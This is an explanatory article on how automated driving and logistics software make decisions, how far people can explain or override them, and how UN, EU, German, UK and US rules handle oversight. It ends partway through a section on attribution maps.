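# Explainability and human intervention in AI systems for automated vehicles and logistics

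## How the systems decide and where people can step in

Automated vehicles are cars, trucks and shuttles in which software does part or all of the driving. Logistics companies use related software to plan delivery routes, set stock levels and assign work to drivers and warehouse staff. Explainability is the extent to which a person can find out why such a system produced a particular decision. An explanation is any account of the decision that a person can understand, such as a sentence, a marked-up camera image or a table of costs. Human intervention means approving, stopping, correcting or overriding the decision. Overriding a decision means replacing it with another, whether the system has only proposed it or is already carrying it out.

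People who can intervene in an automated system's decision cannot always explain it, and those who can explain it cannot always intervene. A driver can brake without knowing why the car is speeding up, and an investigator can find the cause of a crash when it is too late to prevent it. How much a person can find out, and whether they still have time to act on it, depends first on how the software makes decisions.

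### A driving decision in a modular system

For more than two decades, most developers built driving software as a chain of separate modules, and *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes each one. When a car approaches a person who is about to cross the road, its cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) supply raw data. A localisation module compares the data with a map to work out where the car is. Perception software identifies objects in the data and gives each a class, a position and a speed, such as a pedestrian 40 metres ahead walking towards the lane. Prediction software forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds. The planner then computes a path and a speed that slow the car enough to let the person cross, and the control module turns that plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

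An engineer can inspect the result that each module in this chain passes to the next. If the car failed to slow for a pedestrian, the engineer can check whether the object list omitted the pedestrian, the predicted path was wrong, or the planner left too small a margin. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) names this ability to pinpoint a malfunctioning module as the main advantage of the design. But perception and prediction modules often contain neural networks, which produce outputs such as "bicyclist" without giving the reason.

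A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how much such records can explain. On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found from the recorded data that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It first classified her as a vehicle, and later also as an unknown object and a bicyclist. It tracked her until the crash but never predicted her path correctly. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent and that its braking function could not avoid it within its design limits. The design then relied on the human operator, who had about a second to take over. The operator had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The record, which investigators had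 months to analyse, therefore points to errors in classification and prediction, not to sensors that missed the pedestrian.

### The same decision in an end-to-end driving model

An end-to-end driving model is one trained network that turns sensor data into a planned path or control commands. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that developers adopted this approach partly because each hand-over between separate modules can discard information the planner needs. Hand-written rules also cannot cover every rare situation on the road. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, developers commonly train such a model in two phases. The model first learns to copy recorded human driving. Developers then train it on rare and dangerous cases with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that it earns higher scores for desired outcomes.

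In the narrowest version of end-to-end driving, a neural network takes in camera pixels and outputs a steering command. For the pedestrian at the roadside, a person could inspect the image and the command, but the steps between them are only arrays of numbers to which no engineer assigned a meaning. Nobody can readily tell whether the network missed the pedestrian or detected her and misjudged her path. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the robotaxi operator Waymo gives this as its reason for rejecting pure end-to-end driving. Waymo competes with companies that favour that approach, but academic researchers raise the same objection.

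Guan and colleagues point out that "end-to-end" now also covers networks that keep object lists, maps of occupied space or predicted tracks inside them, as many current models do. These networks are end-to-end because developers train all the parts together towards the final driving plan. An engineer can display the intermediate results much as in a modular system, but the display may be incomplete. In the design Waymo published in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the components pass each other readable objects, attributes and road elements, along with learned embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that have no individual meaning. A person who inspects the object list therefore sees only part of what the path generator received.

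NVIDIA's Alpamayo adds an intermediate result in words. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) sets out the steps. The model takes in images from several cameras, the car's recent motion and a text prompt. A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, generates a short passage that links a driving decision to its causes. Another network, the action expert, starts from random noise and refines it in several steps into values for acceleration and curvature, from which the software computes a path. (A curvature of 0.02 per metre corresponds to a circle with a radius of 50 metres.) For training, developers mix a known correct action *a* with noise *ε* in varying proportions *t*:

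z = (1 − t)ε + ta

The network learns the direction *a* − *ε*, which leads from the noise to the action.

A person can read Alpamayo 1's written reasoning and plot its path, but can't interpret the partly refined numbers computed in between. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) describes the path as correctly reflecting the written reasoning. The architecture does not guarantee this, because the action expert, which generates the path, draws on internal data from the images as well as from the text.

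Waymo's system uses one component to fuse camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions, and a vision-language model to provide hints about unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear. Waymo says such models are too slow for real-time control. A separate validation layer, which is partly learned, checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it. Engineers can also inspect which paths this layer rejected and why.

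### A delivery route and a stock order

Planning software in logistics works on a slower problem, and people wrote much more of it down in advance. For a delivery round, the inputs are the orders, the addresses, the vans and their capacities, the drivers' hours and the times at which customers accept deliveries. An optimiser, a program that searches for the cheapest plan among those that satisfy all the constraints, then minimises a total such as

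Σ cᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

where cᵢⱼ is the cost of driving from stop i to stop j, and xᵢⱼ is 1 if the route contains that leg and 0 if it does not.

Suppose one van leaves a depot for customers A, B and C. The drive from the depot takes 10 minutes to A, 15 to B and 20 to C. A to B takes 10 minutes, B to C 10, and A to C 20. Ignoring unloading, the shortest round is A, B, C and home, at 50 minutes. If B accepts deliveries only in the first 15 minutes, the van must go there first, and the best round becomes B, C, A and home, at 55 minutes. This looks odd to a planner because the van visits the nearest customer last, but the reason can be fully worked out. B's time window adds five minutes, and if B accepted a delivery at minute 20, the van could take the shorter round. A planner who knows that B's staff will wait can override the route with good reason.

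Real rounds are harder to explain. With 20 stops and one van, there are about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ possible rounds, counting a round and its reverse as one. Optimisers for large problems often stop at a good plan without proving that no better one exists. The explanation "This was the cheapest route" may then be untrue, even though people can inspect every input and constraint.

Stock orders usually combine a forecast with a short calculation. A common rule sets the order quantity at

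q = μ + zσ − s

or at zero if the result is negative. Here μ is forecast demand until the next delivery can arrive, σ is the typical size of the forecast error, z sets how much protection against shortage the company wants, and s is the stock on hand and already on order. With a forecast of 160 units, an error of 20, a z of 1.645 (about 95 per cent protection if errors follow a normal distribution) and 120 units in stock or on order, the system proposes 73. A planner can check each term, and can raise the forecast for a promotion missing from the sales history. If a neural network produced the 160, the subtraction remains transparent while the number that matters most does not, much as with the perception module in a car.

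### Who drives and who must respond

The standard vocabulary for automated vehicles comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary standard from an engineers' association. It defines the driving task as steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings, responding to them and planning manoeuvres, but not choosing the destination or the time of the trip. An automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole task while it is on, whereas driver assistance performs part of it.

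| SAE level | Who drives while the feature is on | Who must respond when it reaches its limits |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | The person | The person |
| 1 and 2, driver assistance | The person, with help in steering, speed or both | The person, without waiting for a warning |
| 3, conditional automation | The ADS, under set conditions | A person in the vehicle, when the system asks |
| 4 and 5, driverless operation possible | The ADS, at level 4 under set conditions | The ADS, which can bring the vehicle to a stable stop |

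The levels apply to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can pass through several of them on a single trip. They also describe the role the design assigns to people, which may differ from what people do. A driver who stops watching the road with driver assistance on is still the driver. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a chart for the public, states that you are driving with such features on even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering. Even with a product such as Tesla's supervised Full Self-Driving, which can handle nearly the whole trip, the driver remains responsible for it.

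People have four roles around these systems, and their access to the decision differs considerably by role. A **supervising driver** uses driver assistance and must watch the road and the system continuously. A **fallback user** sits in a vehicle with conditional automation and need not watch the road, but must take over when the system issues a transition demand, which is a request to resume driving. SAE International compares the required state of mind to that of someone who will notice a fire alarm without listening for one. For example, if the automated driving system (ADS) meets a crash scene it cannot handle, it issues the demand and the fallback user drives around the obstruction.

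A **remote assistant** works away from the vehicle and supplies information or advice while the ADS keeps driving. In SAE's example, a vehicle stops for an object in its lane, the assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag, and tells the vehicle to proceed. In remote driving, by contrast, the distant person steers, brakes or accelerates. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, tells a US senator that the assistants for Aurora's driverless trucks can only advise, and that the truck acts on a suggestion only when it can do so safely. The **planner or dispatcher** decides which vehicle goes where, or which proposed route and order quantity to release, and takes no part in driving.

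A passenger in a driverless vehicle may have no way to take over. SAE allows designers to rule out a takeover where it would raise the risk of a crash. Decisions also affect people outside the system, such as a pedestrian in the car's path or a courier whose shifts an algorithm has cut. The courier typically learns of the decision after it has taken effect and depends on someone else to change it.

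### How much time each person has

At 45 mph, the limit on the road in Tempe, a car covers about 20 metres every second. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA reports a delay of 99 milliseconds for its model running on the vehicle, during which a car at that speed travels about two metres. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that "Milliseconds really matter" when an object appears from behind a parked car (*Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*). The software or a driver who is already watching has to avoid such a collision.

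Remote assistants are too far away to serve this purpose. In Waymo's reply to the same senator, Ryan McNamara puts the median one-way signal delay at about 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for staff abroad. At the higher figure, a round trip takes half a second, and a vehicle at 45 mph travels ten metres in that time, before the assistant has looked at the scene. McNamara writes that Waymo does not design these requests to help with collision avoidance. An answer takes "a matter of seconds", and the ADS keeps driving while it waits.

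The fallback user also has only seconds to take over. A level 3 system must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds after it issues a takeover request, though SAE sets no exact figure. A planner usually has minutes or hours before the vans leave or the supplier's deadline passes, which is enough time to compare alternatives and call a customer. A review of a courier's lost shifts or a crash can take days or far longer, and can draw on records that nobody had time to read when the decision took effect.

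### Explanations and the loop

These time limits determine which explanations are useful. Before a decision takes effect, a driver can learn what a system handles and where it tends to fail, and a planner can see the costs behind a proposed route. While the system is carrying out a decision, a driver has time for little more than a glance at a display of detected objects or the intended path. Afterwards, an investigator or a courier whose shifts changed can ask for the full reasons, to the extent that someone kept the data.

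Engineers and lawyers also distinguish a human *in the loop*, who must act before a decision takes effect, from a human *on the loop*, who watches and can step in while the decision proceeds without them. A planner who has to approve each route is in the loop, but if the routes go out unless the planner stops them, the planner is on the loop. A supervising driver is on the loop for each movement the assistance system makes. The fallback user fits neither term well because they have no duty to watch until they receive a demand to take over.

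Remote assistants can move between these arrangements within one trip. In Zoox's reply to the senator, Christopher Nalevanko writes that the robotaxi company's remote staff are not "in the loop" until the ADS sends them a request. McNamara says Waymo's ADS can reject advice and resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers.

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was loading children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. No crash occurred. Formally, the agent only advised the automated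 driving system, which could reject the answer, but the car stayed where it was until the answer came and then acted on it. It is unknown whether the car would have driven on without an answer.

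## Why explanation and intervention are required, and what vehicle law says

Correcting errors is the most familiar reason for keeping people involved in automated decisions, though the remote agent in Austin, who was there to help the car, gave an answer that sent it past a stopped school bus. People are also kept involved so that courts can assign responsibility, those affected can contest decisions, and developers can learn from failures. These four reasons rest on different assumptions, and a law that serves one may do little for the others.

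### Four reasons and what they assume

A person can correct an automated decision only if they notice the error in time to change it. They usually also need to know something that the system does not. The planner who knows that customer B's staff will wait for the van meets all these conditions. A driver whose car fails to slow for a pedestrian may notice at once but still be too late to intervene. People's good interventions must also outweigh their mistaken ones. An explanation can help someone notice an error, for instance if the dashboard shows an empty road where a person is standing, but people often notice it first from the car's behaviour.

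To assign responsibility, a court or an insurer has to establish who was in control and what each party could have prevented. If a car hits a parked lorry while its ADS is on, the fallback user may have ignored a transition demand, the manufacturer may have sold software that could not recognise the lorry, or the fleet operator may have left a sensor dirty. The explanation has to distinguish between these causes, but it can come months after the crash. Legislators can reduce the need for such an explanation. In Great Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer compensate people injured by an insured vehicle while it is driving itself. An injured cyclist must show that the vehicle caused the accident, but does not have to show why its software failed.

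People who contest a decision usually don't operate the system that made it. They have to find out that software made the decision, learn the grounds in enough detail to dispute them, and reach someone with the authority to change the result. A courier who lost shifts over a late delivery can dispute the delivery record if the company discloses it. A pedestrian can contest a car's failure to brake only afterwards, through a complaint or a claim for compensation.

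Learning from a failure can prevent more harm than correcting it on the spot, because the same software drives every vehicle in a fleet. Once engineers know why one car passed a school bus, they can change all the others. But they can only learn why if someone kept the data and the data reveal the cause, not just the order of events. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a summary by a British transport research company, compares the recorder in an automated vehicle to an aircraft's black box and describes how its data let investigators reconstruct what the system did. If the system is one large neural network, investigators may still not find out why it acted that way.

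Repairs also take time. According to a UN working paper on artificial intelligence in vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, an online index of papers on vehicle rules, regulated safety systems do not learn gradually on the road. Retraining produces a new version, which the manufacturer must validate and submit for assessment again.

The same explanation rarely suits all four purposes. In a policy paper on self-driving vehicles, the UK government defines explainability as the ability to understand and summarise a model's inner workings, including the factors that went into it. An engineer looking for a fault needs that kind of explanation. The courier and the injured pedestrian need the facts behind one decision, and a supervising driver needs a warning early enough to act on it.

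### Objections to relying on people

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. They accept wrong recommendations (automation bias) and also override correct ones. The policies can also do harm, because an agency can cite human oversight to justify using a flawed algorithm. Green proposes that agencies first justify using the algorithm at all, then show evidence that the planned oversight works.

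His evidence comes largely from people who receive a recommendation and then decide, such as judges who read a risk score. It applies less directly to a driver watching the road, but a remote agent who answers a car's question and a planner who approves routes are in much the same position as the judge.

A small calculation shows how demanding the task is. Suppose a planner reviews 1,000 proposed routes, of which 10 are bad. The planner corrects six of the 10, but also replaces two per cent of the 990 good routes, about 20, with worse ones. The company ends up with 24 bad routes, when without the planner it would have had 10. In general, if *e* is the share of decisions that the system gets wrong, *d* the share of those that the person corrects, and *f* the share of right decisions that the person spoils, intervention reduces the number of errors only if

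e × d > (1 − e) × f

Here the planner could spoil at most about 0.6 per cent of the good routes, or six of them. As the system becomes more accurate, its reviewer can make fewer mistakes before the review does more harm than good. The inequality gives all errors equal weight, but they often differ in severity. If a needless stop causes a minute's delay and a missed danger causes a death, many needless stops are acceptable, provided that the vehicle can stop safely. A power to stop a vehicle is therefore easier to justify than a power to steer it.

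In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person closest to an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, even if that person had little control. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. After the crash in Tempe, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had been looking away from the road, so it's hard to call her blameless. But the NTSB found that Uber's software suppressed any response for one second after it recognised that a collision was imminent, so the audible alert reached her only about 0.2 seconds before impact. The criminal case did not address that design.

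The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) sees the same danger in driver assistance. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers these systems, the driver stays responsible and must monitor the system at all times. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* objects that drivers become less attentive as the systems improve. Its automation specialist, Frank Mütze, calls prolonged monitoring followed by a split-second intervention "a recipe for disaster". A better explanation on the dashboard would not remove this objection, because the driver would still lack attention and time. Legislators can answer it by moving legal responsibility to whoever has control.

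Intervention may also make driving more dangerous if the system already crashes less than people do. Waymo reports that its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries over 127 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had. There is less evidence from outside the company. The insurer Swiss Re found far fewer injury and damage claims over about 25 million Waymo miles, but it did the study with Waymo. A 2024 comparison of crash reports by Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding in *Nature Communications* found that automated vehicles had lower odds of a crash in most situations, but higher odds at dawn and dusk and when turning. Their data covered several companies, so the results are not a direct check on Waymo's figure. Waymo's mileage is also too low to show much about deaths, since US traffic has only a little over one death per 100 million miles.

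Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't show that people shouldn't intervene. Waymo's cars drove those miles with remote assistants available, so the record reflects both the cars and the assistants. Measuring the effect of intervention would require comparing similar trips with and without it. The objection is a good argument against letting a passenger grab the wheel during an emergency manoeuvre, but a very weak one against letting an operator take a whole fleet off the road after discovering a software fault.

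### What the UN rules require of manufacturers

Governments agree on technical rules for vehicles at the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the forum adopted its rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. The rules are in two texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a blog post by a vehicle-security company, explains that the two texts have the same technical requirements but take effect by different routes.

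Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, under which an authority approves a type of vehicle before sale and other countries recognise the approval. The regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the parties to the agreement on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth object, the regulation will take effect around 30 January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported that it would take effect about a month after the June vote, but the formal notification sets the six-month period.

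The Global Technical Regulation falls under a 1998 agreement and does not bind manufacturers directly. The United States takes part in that agreement through the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), its vehicle safety regulator. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each member should begin a national process to adopt all or part of the text. A member that finds it cannot do so notifies the forum in writing and explains why.

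The UN rules on automated driving systems apply from SAE level 3 up to driverless vehicles (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The vehicle categories in Regulation 185 include cars, buses, vans, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

The main duty is to produce a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, describes it as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. One claim for a robotaxi might be that it yields to pedestrians crossing the road at night. The argument would cover which sensors detect them in the dark and how the planner responds. The evidence might include simulations, track tests with dummies and records of night driving. Manufacturers must also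 define the conditions in which the system may operate, such as road types, speed limits, weather and light.

Manufacturers must also run a safety management system, with procedures for controlling risk from development until after the vehicles are in use, and undergo regular internal and external audits. The rules require evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads, and manufacturers must show that their simulations are credible. Sidley quotes a requirement for immediate feedback on whether an attempt to activate the system succeeded. AUTOCRYPT adds that if a feature depends on a fallback user, the system must check that this person is ready before it transfers control.

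After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles on the road, investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities and use what it learns. The draft sorted such events into "critical" and "significant" occurrences, partly by whether someone needed medical attention or a vehicle had to be towed. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the United States, called these thresholds too broad in its comments to NHTSA, giving the example of a person who seeks a bandage at a pharmacy. Higher thresholds would reduce the number of trivial reports but exclude near misses and minor crashes that engineers can learn from before a fatal crash occurs.

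Neither Sidley nor UN News lists any duty to explain an individual driving decision to a passenger, a victim or the public. The closest requirements are the duty to investigate occurrences and the requirement that manufacturers supply information others can use to interpret the recorded data. An approval authority that reads a safety case learns why the manufacturer considers the system safe in general, but not why a particular car braked late.

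End-to-end driving models widen this gap. Japan describes them as black boxes in a paper submitted for a UN meeting in October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs's summary. Its concerns are that the models give limited insight into how they decide, that their behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that the root cause of an accident is difficult to find. Japan proposes that the working group first identify the issues and then discuss whether such models need their own requirements. The Netherlands has suggested instead that manufacturers control AI through their procedures for data, development, testing and monitoring, without special technical tests. Under the rules as adopted, a manufacturer can apparently seek approval for a model whose individual decisions nobody can explain, if the evidence about its overall behaviour is good enough.

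### How firm the UN duties are

The rules rely heavily on judgement. Their general standard, stated in section 3.1 of the draft, requires the system to perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported adopting the rules but objected that this standard has no objective measure. It also considered the provision that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions" impossible to meet in absolute terms, because sensors can become blocked and other road users behave unpredictably.

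Draft guidance, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, leaves the choice of method to the manufacturer, who should explain how it determined and applied the human benchmark. One company might model a reference driver who reacts after a set delay, and another might define how a careful driver behaves in each situation, so two cars could meet the same legal standard by different measures. The authority needs enough expertise to recognise when a benchmark is too easy, and the quality of the approval depends on that expertise at least as much as on the wording of the rule.

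In September 2026 the United Kingdom listed requirements in Regulation 185 that have no specific provision in the assessment chapter, and assessments that match no requirement. The forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The working group has until January 2029 to deliver its final drafts for a second phase of amendments. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement by the international motoring federation FIA, describes the rules as the beginning of an evolving framework, not as definitive validation of the technology.

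Countries can go further than the UN text. On 30 July 2026, China published GB 44721:2026, a mandatory standard for level 3 and level 4 vehicles that will apply to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027. When a level 3 vehicle brings itself to a stop because nobody has taken over, the standard prohibits the system from blocking the fallback user from intervening.

### The EU's AI Act and why most of it stops short of cars

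The European Union's AI Act sets detailed duties on transparency and human oversight for high-risk systems. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight measures. Where applicable, they must also describe the system's capabilities for explaining its output, though the article does not expressly require providers to build such capabilities.

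Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to choose not to use the system, to disregard or reverse its output, and to halt it safely with a stop button or similar procedure. Awareness of automation bias is a weak answer to Green's objection, since a person can know about the bias and still have it. But because the article requires oversight to be effective, an authority at least has grounds to ask for evidence that it is.

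Articles 13 and 14 do not apply directly to type-approved cars. An AI safety component in such a car can count as high-risk, because the EU's vehicle-approval laws are listed in Section B of the Act's Annex I. But Article 2(2) exempts products covered by that section from nearly all of the Act, including these two articles. The Act instead amends the vehicle laws so that the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new technical rules under them. Duties on explanation and oversight can therefore apply to cars later, in a form adapted to type approval.

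For a type-approved vehicle, the vehicle rules apply from the outset, so a lane-keeping system does not need an exception from Article 14 of the AI Act. The road safety report by the inspection company DEKRA (2025) could suggest otherwise, because it describes driver assistance as high-risk under the Act and then mentions exceptions for systems already assessed under vehicle law. European Union rules for fully automated vehicles already require a safety management system and documents that demonstrate freedom from unreasonable safety risk, much like the UN texts.

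The Act does apply to some roadside systems. Annex III classes AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic. Software that closes motorway lanes after detecting a crash would probably qualify, while a haulier's route optimiser would not. The motorway system's operators would then have to be able to interpret its output and override it. Drivers caught in the closure would not gain a right to an explanation, because Article 86, which grants that right for certain decisions based on high-risk systems, expressly excludes the Annex III group that contains road traffic. The right can apply to systems that allot work to drivers and couriers, which fall into another group.

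None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for Annex III systems, including road traffic systems, to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products now apply from 2 August 2028, though Article 2(2) will still exempt type-approved vehicles from most of the Act.

### A supervisor in Germany and an accountable company in Britain

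German law is unusually specific about what a driverless vehicle must present to a person. Since 2021, the Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless vehicles in approved operating areas if a natural person acts as technical supervisor. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle continuously. If the vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, it must first bring itself to a minimal risk condition. It must then propose manoeuvres and supply data to assess the situation, so that the supervisor can decide whether to approve one.

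The supervisor is in the loop for this decision and can also deactivate the automated driving function at any time. The vehicle must check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies and refuse it if it would endanger someone. The law thus guards against errors by both the supervisor and the vehicle, which the arrangement in Austin failed to do.

The law requires the supervisor's data to show the situation around the vehicle, but it does not require an explanation of why the software ranked one manoeuvre above another. This is arguably the right choice for correcting errors, because a supervisor who can see a cyclist behind the lorry can reject a manoeuvre without knowing how the network calculated it. Automation bias is still a risk, however, because a supervisor may readily approve a plausible manoeuvre when the vehicle offers no alternative. A supervisor who sees only the data the vehicle selected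 may also miss whatever the vehicle missed.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 focuses on who is responsible for the vehicle. The government authorises a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring or controlling it. The safety principles under the Act must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company, the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to qualify as self-driving. In a vehicle that may need someone to take over, the "user-in-charge" is immune from prosecution for how it drives itself, but must resume driving after a transition demand. A vehicle that needs no such person has a licensed operator, who must detect and respond to problems during a journey.

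The immunity directly addresses the moral crumple zone by making people responsible again only when control returns to them. This works only if they can take over in the time they have. The Act also makes it an offence for companies to withhold safety information from the regulator or provide false information, and the regulator can suspend or withdraw an authorisation.

The Act provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future harm, without assigning blame, so lessons can be drawn before a verdict is reached. It gives pedestrians no general right to learn why a vehicle made a particular decision. The government has planned for the full system to be operating in the second half of 2027, and regulations will supply much of the detail.

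### California and US federal rules

In California, companies need permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test automated vehicles or offer them to the public. The department can suspend a permit, which takes all of a company's driverless vehicles off public roads at once. The state's Vehicle Code requires manufacturers to keep sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. For vehicles with a human operator, it also requires an accessible way to switch the automated system off and take control.

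State law added duties for driverless vehicles from 1 July 2026. Manufacturers must staff an emergency telephone line and fit the vehicles with a device that lets people at the scene speak to the company. When emergency officials mark an area as closed, the company has two minutes to direct its vehicles to leave or avoid it. Police can also issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless vehicle breaks a traffic rule. These duties do not require the vehicle or the company to explain the vehicle's driving on the spot.

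The United States has no comparable federal regulation for automated driving. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which by law must be objective and specific. NHTSA has examined 81 of these standards to see how they could apply to automated vehicles, including designs without conventional controls. The agency can order a recall if a vehicle has a safety defect, and the remedy may be new software for the whole fleet. It also requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or driver assistance, and in 2026 it sought to renew a reduced version of these reports for three years.

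A safety case is hard to fit into this system because it is an argument, whereas a federal standard needs a repeatable test. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that rules about internal processes set no minimum level of safety and depend on the reviewer's judgement. But no fixed set of tests can cover every situation on the road, so the UN working group relied less on them. Sidley expects that the United States will almost certainly not write the UN text into its regulations, though the text may still influence what US regulators accept as good evidence.

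NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026 it opened a public consultation that is due to run for a year. Possible topics include safety cases, remote assistance and the design of displays and controls. Congress is also considering the SELF DRIVE Act, which would expand the agency's authority and replace differing state rules with a clearer federal framework. Until binding rules exist, federal regulators respond to problems mainly after they occur, through crash reports, investigations and recalls.

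### Driverless machines in warehouses and yards

Much of the automation in logistics operates off public roads. An automated forklift or driverless yard vehicle can fall under the EU Machinery Regulation, which will apply from 20 January 2027. The regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery as machinery that can travel and work without constant interaction with an operator. Where relevant, such machinery must have a supervisory function and must be unable to operate when that function is inactive.

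The function must give a supervisor, who may be elsewhere, a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning, and warn of existing or imminent dangerous situations. The supervisor may use it only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. These actions are possible only when the supervisor can see the machine's working area, directly or through cameras, and its protective devices are working.

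If a forklift halts in an aisle because a pallet has slipped, the supervisor can look at the scene and send the forklift to a safe bay, but cannot use this function to drive it around the pallet. The regulation limits the harm a mistaken intervention can cause, which differs between stopping a machine and steering it. It does not require the forklift to explain why it halted, but the supervisor must receive enough information to judge whether intervention is safe.

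### Who must understand what, and who can change it

The table lists the main roles under these laws. Most duties concern the state of the system, the situation around it or the general case for its safety, and few concern the reasons for a single decision.

| Person or body | Must be able to understand | Must be able to stop or change |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising driver (UN Regulation 171) | The road ahead and what the assistance system is doing | The vehicle's steering and speed at any time |
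| Fallback user (UN Regulation 185) | Whether the ADS is on, and when it requests a takeover | The driving, once control has passed to them |
| Manufacturer (UN Regulation 185) | Safety-relevant events in its vehicles and their causes | The software, with a new assessment where required |
| Approval authority (UN Regulation 185) | The safety case, the management system and the test evidence | Whether the vehicle type receives approval |
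| Overseer of high-risk AI in road traffic (EU AI Act, from 2 December 2027) | The system's abilities, limits and output | Whether to use, override or halt the system |
| Technical supervisor (German Road Traffic Act) | The traffic situation and the manoeuvres the vehicle proposes | Approval of a manoeuvre and deactivation of the ADS |
| Licensed operator of a vehicle without a user-in-charge (UK Act) | Problems that arise during a journey | The response to those problems |
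| Emergency officials (California) | How to reach the company responsible for the vehicle | Which areas its vehicles must leave or avoid |
| NHTSA (US federal law) | Reported crashes and possible safety defects | Vehicles with a safety defect, through recalls |
| Supervisor of autonomous mobile machinery (EU, from 20 January 2027) | The machine's movement, position and any danger | Stopping, restarting or moving it to a safe position |
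| Pedestrians and other road users | No general right to the reasons for a driving decision | No direct control, only complaints or claims afterwards |

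## Explaining a driving decision by its inputs, by alternatives and by rules

Few of these laws require anyone to give the reasons for a single driving decision. Engineers often want them anyway, such as when a test car brakes on an empty road. They can mark the parts of the camera image that influenced the decision, or look for a change to the scene that would have led to a different one. They can also build the planner from scoring functions and rules that a person can read. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what caused the decision. Faithfulness is hard to check because a wrong explanation can look as convincing as a right one.

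### Attribution maps

An attribution map, or saliency map, is an image that marks which inputs most affected a model's output. To make one, an engineer needs the trained network, an input image and one number that the network computes from it, such as a score for braking. For an input *x* and a score *S*, the simplest map is the gradient:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

It gives each pixel a value that is large if a slight change in that pixel would change the score a lot.

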